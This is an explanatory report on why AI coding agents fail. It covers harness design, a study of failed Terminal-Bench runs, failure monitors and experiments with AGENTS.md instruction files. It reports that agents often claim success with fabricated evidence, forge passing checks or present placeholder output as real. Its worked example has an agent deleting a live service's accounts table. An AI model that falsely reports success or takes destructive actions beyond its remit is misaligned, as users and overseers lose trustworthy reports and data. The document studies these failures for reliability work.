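# Why AI coding agents fail: context, tools, feedback and autonomy

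## How a coding agent is built, and four ways it can fail

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used examples. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works on it, often for many steps, without further help.

The language model itself only takes in text and puts out text. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists what a model cannot do alone: keep a record from one exchange to the next, execute code, look up anything newer than its training, or install the packages a job needs. Even an ordinary chat needs a program around the model that stores the earlier messages and sends them in again with each new one. In a coding agent the surrounding program is the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the commands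 the model asks for, checks permissions and controls when the run stops. Hence the formula that Trivedy made popular, agent = model + harness, in which everything that isn't the model belongs to the harness. (Some papers call the harness a scaffold. A benchmark's "evaluation harness" is something else, a program that wraps a whole agent in order to grade it.)

A harness can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines: a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. The largest have about a million lines. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, are nevertheless in the same range as those of much larger systems, although the systems ran different models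 at different dates. Most of the extra code in the big products is for safety, error recovery, cost control and extensions.

### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" from start to finish. Suppose auth.ts contains a program's login code, and a second file, auth.test.ts, contains the tests. These are short programs that run the login code and report whether it works correctly, and three of them fail.

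The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at this step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains in Codex. It includes general instructions, tool definitions, and a message describing which folders commands may write to, whether they can reach the network, and when to ask the user first. Any standing instructions from the user or the project come next, often in a file called AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code), followed by the current folder and finally the request. The tool definitions are also text. For instance, all the model receives about Codex's shell tool is a name, a one-line description and a list of inputs (the command, the folder to run it in, and a time limit).

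The model's first reply is a request to run `npm test`, the project's test command. The harness checks that the rules allow this, has the operating system run it, and adds the output, three failures, to the context. Then it calls the model again. The second reply is a request to read both files, and the third is a request to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests. This time all three tests pass. The fourth reply contains only text, a report that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because there is no tool call to run. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, stresses a point that beginners often get wrong: the model only writes the request, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool.

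In pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool_definitions + project_notes + request
repeat:
    if context is nearly full: context = shorten(context)
    reply = model(context)
    context = context + reply
    if reply has no tool calls: return reply
    for each call in reply:
        if permitted(call): result = run(call)
        else: result = "refused"
        context = context + result
    if the turn or cost limit is reached: stop
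```

The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole conversation every time, and each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens (units of text, often fragments of words) that one call can use, input and output combined. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction, and recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again with every request.

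The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whatever state the code is in. The basic loop doesn't check the model's closing statement in the example, that all three tests now pass, against the test results. Anthropic's toolkit also sets no default limit on turns or spending. A user can add one, but a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped this run before the edit.

### The same task, broken four times

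Context, tools, feedback and permissions enter the loop at different points, and any one of them can fail while the other three work.

The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product that an OpenAI team built entirely with Codex, and concludes that anything the agent cannot access in context effectively does not exist for it. A decision that engineers made in a chat thread is unavailable to the agent, as it would be to a colleague who joined three months later. Suppose that auth.ts is a generated file that a build script rewrites from a template every night, and that nobody put this in AGENTS.md. The agent edits auth.ts, the tests pass, and the agent reports its work accurately, but that night the script overwrites the fix. Adding text does not solve the problem by itself. Lopopolo's team first tried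 one big instruction file, which crowded out the task and the code and filled up with outdated rules.

The tool surface is the set of tools the harness offers, with their descriptions, input formats and outputs. Barbaste and colleagues found that it ranges from a single shell tool in Mini-SWE-Agent to 43 separate tools in Claude Code. A poorly designed tool can make an agent fail even when the model has every fact it needs and a correct plan. For example, the plan might call for two changes to auth.ts, made with an edit tool that works by line number. The first change adds three lines near the top of the file, which moves everything below it down. The second change still uses the old line numbers, so it lands three lines too high and overwrites the end of another function. Tests that used to pass now fail, and the agent spends its next turns repairing the damage. An edit tool that finds a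 passage by its wording would have put the second change in the intended place.

Feedback is any signal from outside the model that shows whether an action worked, such as a test result, a compiler error or a reviewer's objection. In the successful run, the feedback came from the second `npm test`, but nothing in the loop forces the model to run that command. The model can instead make a faulty edit, reread the file and reply that the tests pass. Because that reply contains no tool call, the run ends with the bug in place. UT Austin recounts a real example, in which an agent made by LangChain, a company that sells software for building agents, reread its own code and stopped. A rule that made the agent run its checks contributed more than any other change to its later gain on a benchmark. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) calls a polite instruction not to report false success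 the weakest control, and wants ordinary code to compare the report with the real state. Many harnesses can run such code as a hook, which is a script that runs at a fixed point in the loop. A hook at the end of a run can start the tests and, as Trivedy describes, send the model back to work with the error message if they fail.

Permissions are the rules and credentials (keys that give access to services) that determine what the agent can do without asking a person. The other three parts help the model choose a good action and carry it out, while a permission rule can stop a bad action whatever the model has chosen. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that begins with `npm` without approval and require approval for the rest. The run continues after a refusal. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports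 that it cannot proceed.

In the fourth version of the task, the tests fail because old accounts clutter the database they use. The agent empties the accounts table, and all three tests pass. But the database address in the project's settings belongs to the live service, and the credential next to it allows deletion, so the agent has deleted the live service's accounts. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can easily reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that actions on databases and other remote systems can't be undone this way. Other safeguards may also cover less than a user realizes. Codex can run shell commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and networks they can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so any tool that the user connects from outside needs its own safeguards.

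### The repair test

Each of the four accidents could have been prevented by a change to the agent's setup. This suggests sorting real failures by which single change to context, tools, feedback or permissions would have prevented each one. We call this rule the repair test.

| Kind of failure | What happened | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The model acted on missing, wrong, outdated or excessive information | Different text in front of the model before it acted |
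| Tools | The model had no means of taking a sound step, or the tool carried the step out badly | A different tool, description, input format or output |
| Feedback | The agent continued or stopped after a mistake, and no signal exposed it | A check whose result reaches the model |
| Permissions | The agent did harm that its rules and credentials should have ruled out | A narrower rule, credential or sandbox, or a person's approval |

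If none of these changes would have prevented a failure, the failure is due to the model. A clear example is an agent that misreads the bug on every attempt even though it has the right files, good tools and a reliable test suite.

A failure can be of several kinds at once, because it belongs to every kind whose repair would have worked. Any of three changes would have saved the fix to the generated file: a line in AGENTS.md, a rule against writing to that file, or a test command that rebuilds the project first. The emptied table is both a permissions failure and a context failure, since a note that the address was live might have been enough to prevent it. A tally that gives each failure a single label will therefore depend on who does the labelling.

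The test has deeper problems. An experimenter can run the task again with one thing changed, but after an accident, people can only judge what would have happened. The test also identifies a repair, which may not correct the cause. A rule against deletion would have saved the accounts table however poor the model's reasoning was. Some rule or check would have stopped almost any disaster, so the test tends to place the fault outside the model.

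### Where the scheme comes from

The four kinds of failure come from what practitioners wrote in 2026 about "harness engineering". The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used the phrase on 5 February in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026). He meant the habit of building something, whenever an agent makes a mistake, that keeps it from making that mistake again. Usually this was a new line in AGENTS.md or a small program, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs a selection of the tests. He said he knew of no accepted term for this habit.

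Six days later, OpenAI published a post by Lopopolo with the phrase in its title. His team had produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. He blamed the slow start on an underspecified environment and wrote that the remedy for a failure was almost never to "try harder". Instead, the team looked for missing "tools, guardrails, documentation", which roughly match three of the four kinds. Much of the post covers the remaining kind, describing how the team gave Codex logs, measurements and a browser so that it could see the effects of its own changes.

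Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was interested in OpenAI's post but wary of it. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), she observed that the body of the post mentions a harness only once, and suspected that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. She also said that the post lacked an account of how the team verified that the product did what it should, and noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing in code that AI can maintain. It is slightly unclear who deserves credit for the term. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), a post on the engineer Addy Osmani's site, credits Trivedy, while Barbaste and colleagues say that Hashimoto first used it in passing and Trivedy then defined it.

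Böckeler's fuller treatment, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), separates the harness that an agent's maker builds in from the outer one that users add for their own code. She divides the outer harness's controls into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which observe what it has done and help it correct itself. In the login example, a note in AGENTS.md about the generated file would be a guide, and `npm test` is a sensor. An agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and if it has only guides, nothing shows whether the rules worked. Guides and sensors can each be "computational", meaning ordinary deterministic software such as tests and type checkers, or "inferential", meaning the judgement of another language model, which costs more and gives less consistent results.

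Guides correspond fairly well to context, and sensors to feedback. Tools fall into both of Böckeler's categories, and permissions have no clear place in either, although blocking a command can prevent an agent from emptying a database table. Böckeler acknowledges that neither computational nor inferential sensors reliably catch a misdiagnosed problem, a misunderstood instruction or an unnecessary feature. No sensor can establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted.

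Other four-part lists divide the subject differently. Macedo requires a loop, a tool interface, context management and control mechanisms, which include both verification and limits and so put feedback and permissions in one category. *Agent Harness Engineering* lists the system prompt, tools, context and subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job) as the four things to configure. A blog post by Ankit Mishra, *The reason most coding agents fail isn't the model — it's the architecture*, lists too little context, checks left to the model's own judgement, loops without a limit, and tools that return too much text. Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes eleven aspects of harness engineering. There is no agreed standard, and the loop itself doesn't require four categories. The four used here are useful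 because each corresponds to something a developer can change.

### The claim that most failures lie outside the model

Much of this writing relies on the claim that when a coding agent fails, the fault usually lies in what surrounds the model. *Agent Harness Engineering* quotes the firm HumanLayer as saying, "it's not a model problem. It's a configuration problem." Mishra goes further, arguing that none of his four kinds of failure concerns model quality, because he watched four different models fail in the same ways inside the same architecture. But he gives no counts, and the models could have failed alike because they shared a weakness. Benchmark runs in which one model scores very differently in different harnesses are better evidence. They show that the harness matters, but not how much a better model would have improved the results in the same harness.

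The claim also suits the people who make it. LangChain, which published Trivedy's post, sells software for building harnesses. Developers can rewrite AGENTS.md in an afternoon but cannot retrain the model, so they naturally look for faults in the harness, whether or not the faults began there.

"Most failures lie outside the model" can mean that a change to the harness would have prevented most of them, or that the model's own weaknesses did not cause them. The first could be true even if the second is false. The boundary between model and harness also moves. Trivedy notes that companies now train models inside their own harnesses, so changing a tool's logic can make the model perform worse. He also expects models to take over some of the planning and checking that harnesses do today. *Agent Harness Engineering* gives an example of the boundary moving. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap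 up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, and developers wrote harness code to counteract this. Because a harness change could address it, the early stopping counted as a harness failure in the first sense. A later model, Opus 4.6, largely lost the habit, so the code was no longer needed.

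## 1,184 failed terminal runs: how one early mistake decides the outcome

To judge whether the model or its surroundings are at fault, we need records of agents failing. In July 2026, researchers at University College London (UCL) published an unusually detailed set from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works on a computer by typing commands, for instance to set access rights on a shared folder or to build a website inside a Git repository. Automatic tests check the final state of the machine and report only a pass or a fail. To find out when and why runs went wrong, the researchers read the runs' trajectories, which are full records of every model step, command and result.

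The team collected records of 3,843 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model ran in three harnesses, the tiny Mini-SWE-Agent and the more elaborate Terminus 2 and OpenHands. Most of the runs came from the collection behind *CodeTracer* (2026), a system for tracing where a coding agent went wrong. After the team removed runs that timed out or had incomplete records, 1,794 remained, covering 89 tasks and more than 63,000 steps. Of these, 1,184 failed.

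Claude models drafted the annotations, and people checked and settled every label. Two of four annotators worked independently on each failed run, using a fixed codebook. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The UCL annotators reached high scores of 0.83 on why a run failed and at least 0.94 on when, using a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for nearby steps. *CodeTracer*'s annotators, who also marked the step where each failure began, reached 0.73 without partial credit. But if both UCL annotators started from the same Claude draft, some of their agreement may come from the draft.

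### Three moments in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the step that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the run could no longer recover. The first visible sign is the first output that showed something was wrong. The recovery window is the interval from the decisive error to lock-in, and the visibility delay is the interval from the decisive error to the first visible sign.

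The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. The median recovery window was one step, though 39% of the runs had no window and 239 runs, about a fifth of the total, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, about ten steps after the decisive error, and more than a quarter of the runs never showed one. In a typical failure, the agent had no evidence of the error until well after it could have recovered.

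Lock-in is the least certain of these measurements because the annotators judged it in hindsight. They knew the run had failed and looked for the point after which it could no longer succeed. A better agent might have recovered from the same point.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 trajectories from terminal work, software repair and biological data analysis. In the terminal tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Mistakes cluster because later steps build on the files, folders and beliefs that earlier steps left behind.

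Yet Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and failed gradually through several weak decisions. The UCL annotators assigned a decisive error to all 1,184 failures, so they may have marked turning points in some runs that had none. The two studies aren't independent, since Rahman's team also used *CodeTracer*'s runs.

### Two runs, step by step

In the first of two trajectories that the UCL team published in detail, GPT-5, running in Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a Git repository and commit the result. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the folder containing `.git` and move there with `cd`. The command printed nothing. Since `cd` also prints nothing when it works, the agent assumed it was inside the repository, but it was still in `/app`, where it had started.

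The command probably didn't return an error when it should have. If the search finds nothing, the `dirname` tool that the agent used turns the empty result into a dot, the shell's name for the current folder. Moving to the current folder succeeds and changes nothing.

At step 6 the agent asked Git for the current branch and tried to create a new one. The record again shows no output, although Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so something may have suppressed the message. The annotators placed lock-in at this step. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote the site's pages into `/app` and saw no errors, because web pages can be saved in any folder. At step 23 the agent ran `git add -A` to stage its work, and Git finally reported that the folder was not a repository. That was 17 steps after lock-in and 21 after the decisive error. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder,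 would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

This run also shows that "lock-in" can be a loose term. The study describes the agent's commitment to the wrong folder as irreversible, but the pages still existed at step 23, and the agent could easily have moved them. It stayed locked in because it never revisited its assumption about the folder.

The second trajectory comes from Gemini in Mini-SWE-Agent. The task was to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with rules about who could use it. The agent first ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`. The `sudo` program runs a command with administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", which means the program isn't installed, but the agent took it to mean that it had no administrator rights.

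The agent's next command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. A shell runs the part after `&&` only if the first part succeeds, so getting the same `sudo` error again was evidence that the agent had just created the folder. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create it, tried a folder under `/tmp`, got the same error twice more, and finally built everything in its home folder. There it set the group, owner and access rules, then ran a check. The check showed that the rules were correct but applied to the wrong folder. It also showed that the folder's owner was root, the administrator account. The agent had been running as root all along and only needed to leave out `sudo`.

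### Nine root causes

The annotators gave each decisive error one of nine causes, in three groups.

| Group | Root cause | What the agent did or met | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the machine | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misunderstood a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
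| | Ignored signal | Carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy but executed it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
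| | Other | Fell outside the scheme | 0.6% |

The researchers call an error epistemic if the information needed to avoid it was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. They conclude that coding agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they can't do the task.

That conclusion depends on a broad meaning of "available". In the website run, nothing in the model's context gave its current folder, but the information counted as available because one more command would have revealed it. Not thinking to run that command could just as well be classed as a lack of skill, which would make the error one of competence. The narrower categories overlap too. The study counts the `sudo` run as a false premise, although the premise came from misreading an error message. The categories also describe what went wrong in the agent's work, not what would have prevented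 it, so they don't correspond directly to failures of context, tools, feedback and permissions.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual percentages. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, and their share ranged from 44% for Qwen in OpenHands to 80% for Claude in Terminus 2. Rahman and colleagues, using different categories, found that the first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning. Invalid commands were common in their data, but they usually resulted from an earlier error.

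Pass rates in the UCL study varied much more than the leading cause of failure did, ranging from 19% for Gemini in Mini-SWE-Agent to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands. Gemini's rate rose to 40% in Terminus 2, while Kimi's stayed between 31% and 33% in all three harnesses. The researchers warn that these comparisons are observational, but changing the harness apparently made a large difference to some models' pass rates without changing the kind of mistake that most often caused them to fail.

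### Receiving an error message and acting on it

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside Terminal-Bench, in runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated the business software ServiceNow almost entirely through its API. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of rejected requests and shell errors. The agent usually got past individual errors, and tasks failed because it couldn't make progress.

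An error message only helps if it changes the agent's assumptions. In the `sudo` run, the agent received the same message four times and moved from folder to folder, but it never reconsidered its assumption that it lacked permission. Checking which user it was logged in as would have been a useful response.

But the gap between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates how often agents neglect warnings. The study counts every response in a successful run, which has no lock-in, but only the responses made before lock-in in a failed run. The median recovery window is one step, and the first sign of an error usually comes about ten steps after it, so many failed runs may have had no relevant signal to respond to in time. Some of the gap therefore reflects late feedback, which an earlier check could correct, but the study's figures don't show how much.

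Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that the quality of feedback matters a good deal. In software repair, agents did not notice the first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests showed them the problem and passing tests confirmed the fix. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. When no error message appeared, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman's team calls the recovery results directional because the samples were small. The two kinds of task also differ in ways other than feedback, so better tests alone might not close the gap.

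### What agents did after lock-in

Few agents stopped once their run was beyond recovery. The UCL team classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of the remaining steps. It also calculated each behaviour's share of the total wasted work.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
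| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most effort when they repaired the wrong problem. Each repair can look sensible even though the diagnosis behind all of them is wrong, so the agent has no obvious reason to stop. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, so the researchers suggest capping the effort an agent spends on a repair.

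Giving agents more steps seldom helps. *CodeTracer* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0% of tasks within 40 steps and 41.7% within 100, but did not improve with limits of 150 or more. GPT-5 did not improve after 40 steps. Runs that had committed to a wrong hypothesis mostly used the extra steps for redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits.

Fabricated success was more common than the last row of the table suggests. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed results or completion based on fake evidence, often alongside other unproductive behaviour. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these cases, with the median exactly at lock-in. The UCL researchers conclude that agents fabricate because they have already failed.

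This order of events is plausible, but the team's way of measuring it may favour that conclusion. Once an agent substitutes a fake result for a real one, the run looks lost, so an annotator who knows the outcome may place lock-in at that step even when the agent still had a workable option.

Other evidence does link fabrication to tasks the agent can't do. *CodeTracer*'s annotators found that on tasks no model could solve, all the models behaved similarly, inventing evidence, presenting placeholder output as real results, or stopping early. Rahman and colleagues saw agents simulate finished runs and forge passing checks, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose them. A study of 20,574 real sessions found false reports of success outside benchmarks too.

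### How much a monitor could foresee

A second system could watch the run and warn of an early decisive error that the agent misses. The UCL team tested this with an automatic monitor that received only the trajectory so far. When it flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But the median warning came exactly at lock-in, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point.

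Part of the difficulty was that the monitor didn't know what the agent was supposed to achieve. With only the name of the task, it caught 18.2% of failures during the run. When the researchers added the task's requirements, it caught 28.8%. The improvement depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Cause of failure | Caught with the task name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |
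| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |

An ignored requirement may produce no errors, unlike a missing package or a dead network connection, which produces errors that anyone can recognise. If the agent creates a folder in the wrong place, every command can still succeed, and only a monitor that has the requested location can detect the mistake. The monitor raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early stages of successful runs, so it wasn't simply predicting that hard tasks would fail. Even with the requirements, though, it missed about seven failures in ten.

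Finding the first mistake is hard even after the run has finished. Rahman and colleagues gave complete trajectories to six strong models, and the best of them on terminal tasks, GPT-5.5, identified the exact first mistake in 32.3% of failed runs. When the models only had to decide whether a run had failed, the top score was 88% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Calling every run a failure would have scored about 86%, because three quarters of the terminal runs in that test contained a failure.

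Training on labelled mistakes helped more than using a larger model. Rahman's team trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to mark each step of a trajectory as right or wrong. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%. Scout made this choice after the attempts had ended, so the experiment didn't test the harder problem of stopping an agent during a one-step recovery window.

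### Whether newer models fail the same way

The models in the UCL study date from 2025, and none passed more than 45% of its runs in any harness. Models have improved a great deal since then. Terminal-Bench lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8% on version 2.1, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026. These scores aren't directly comparable with the UCL results because the UCL runs were filtered, but current models would probably avoid many of the 1,184 failures.

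The study also excludes runs that timed out or broke off, so it misses failures in which an agent repeated a useless command until time ran out. The true share of agents that get stuck in loops may therefore be higher than 15%. Later versions of the benchmark reduce this problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely reach the limit. Faulty tasks can also distort failure counts. According to Snorkel AI, version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had instructions that didn't match their tests, while others allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions.

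The best evidence on newer models is *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026), an analysis by the data company Turing. Turing contributed tasks to the benchmark and sells training data, so it has an interest in showing where models fall short. Park's team selected 45 of its hardest tasks and ran each one eight times with each of ten combinations of model and harness, including GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code. After removing faults in the harnesses and tests, the team classified 2,980 failures.

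Only 1.8% of these agents failed to deliver a usable result. In 38.4% of failures the agent had misread the problem, and in another 28.8% it had left out a stated requirement. These categories resemble the UCL study's categories of false premises and specification neglect, partly because each task was designed with a known trap, which the team used to classify the failure.

In 65.4% of the failures, the agent ran its own checks, saw them pass and declared success. The checks were real, not fabricated, but they tested the agent's mistaken idea of the task. In one case an agent ran its program 100 times to show that the output never changed, but it divided the work among the program's parallel tasks the same way every time. When the benchmark's test varied the division, the output changed.

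As a result, the agent's own checking was almost useless as a sign of success. Agents ran a validation command in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones. Park argues that a useful check must be able to show that the agent misread the task. Two proposals are to have a separate process derive the requirements from the original instructions and to search for counterexamples, but Park's team hasn't tested either.

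## Repository instruction files: does telling an agent more help it?

Misread tasks and unchecked assumptions caused many of the failures on Terminal-Bench, so an obvious remedy is to tell the agent more before it starts. Developers mostly do this with AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, files of standing instructions kept in a project's repository (its folder of code and change history). In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

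The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Half of the projects have a rule that the agent must check its work before declaring it done. Almost three quarters of the instructions come without a reason. Agents draft some of these files. Claude Code's `/init` command makes the agent survey the repository and write a CLAUDE.md, and the standard opening line of these generated files appears in 11.5% of the instruction sets that Zarzycki collected.

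According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex can combine instruction files from several folders. It takes at most one file from each folder, starting at the project's top folder and ending at the user's working folder, and joins them in that order. Later instructions override earlier ones. By default, Codex stops adding files once they reach 32 KiB in total, so if the files are very long, it leaves out the most specific ones first. Since September 2026, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context, "not enforced configuration", and recommends using a hook to block any action that must never happen.

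People expect an instruction file to help an agent navigate the code, run the right commands and follow the project's conventions, and therefore to solve more tasks.

### The ETH Zurich experiment

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve more tasks. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, but none had an instruction file written by its developers. The team therefore built a second benchmark, now called CTXBench, from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did. They started with 5,694 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept 138 as tasks. Many had no usable tests, so Codex wrote new ones. The team checked that the new tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' solution. They also corrected the tests for 25 tasks by hand because those tests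 required details missing from the task description.

Each agent attempted each CTXBench task with no instruction file, with a file that it had generated using its maker's recommended command, and with the developers' own file. These are the success rates:

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
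| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, model-written files lowered the success rate by about two percentage points and developer-written files raised it by about two. The often-quoted 4% gain for developer-written files is relative. Each figure for a single agent has a standard error of around four points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered the average by half a point. The February abstract nevertheless reported that context files "tend to reduce task success rates". A later version of the paper calls both the drop and the gain marginal and not statistically significant.

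The effect on steps and cost was much clearer. On CTXBench, model-written files added an average of 3.9 steps per run and raised the cost by 23%, while developer-written files added 3.3 steps and raised the cost by 19%. With developer-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 and Sonnet's from $1.15 to $1.30. These increases were statistically significant.

### Why the files added work

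The files affected what the agents did. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (text a model produces while working out its next step) with the developers' files than with none. The researchers infer from this that the added requirements made the tasks harder. Cost was not clearly related to the file's length, which suggests that the agents' extra activity cost more than the text of the file.

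The developers wanted some of that activity. A maintainer who asks for a full test run before every change presumably wants one even when the change is correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* graded code only by whether it passed the tests, so an agent got no credit for following the project's commit format or avoiding an unwanted dependency. The files did little for test results, but the experiment did not measure whether they made the changes more acceptable to the maintainers.

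Codebase overviews in the instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real solution had changed. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, even though the text was already in its context.

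But an overview can help if the agent has nothing else to read. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. In another test, they removed only the overview from the model-written files, and GPT-5.2's success on CTXBench fell from 68.1% to 62.3%. That drop could be chance (p = 0.15), and there was almost none on SWE-bench Lite, but these results don't prove that overviews are useless. Removing the instructions about testing cut the cost on CTXBench by about a fifth without significantly reducing success.

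### Why other experiments disagree

Three other papers from 2026 report experiments on similar questions: *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri), and *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues).

| Study | Agent and model | Tasks | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
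| Lulla and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 124 small pull requests | Developers' file or none | Median time down 29%; correctness not measured |
| Khatri | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.5 | 17 pull requests from 3 projects | No file, full file, or notes to read on demand | No detectable change in success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 58 tasks of borderline difficulty | No rules or seven sets of general rules | Success up 7–14 points |

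Lulla's team found that Codex worked faster with an instruction file and that its median output fell by 17%. Khatri suggests that this differs from the ETH result because Lulla's team tested Codex and Gloaguen's tested Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen's team also tested Codex, and Codex's costs with GPT-5.2 rose more than any other agent's. Task size may matter more. Lulla's team used only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, and finding the right place to edit is a larger part of such small jobs. They also selected instruction files that covered conventions, project structure and a description of the project. They checked 50 of the results for plausibility but did not test whether the faster runs produced correct code.

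Khatri's experiment is too small to settle the matter. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri's inspection of runs that narrowly failed is more useful. In one, the program should have renewed a login credential before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri found no missing fact about the project that a general instruction file could have supplied, and attributes these failures to a lack of skill. Under the repair test, most of them would count as model failures, although a task-specific note might have helped.

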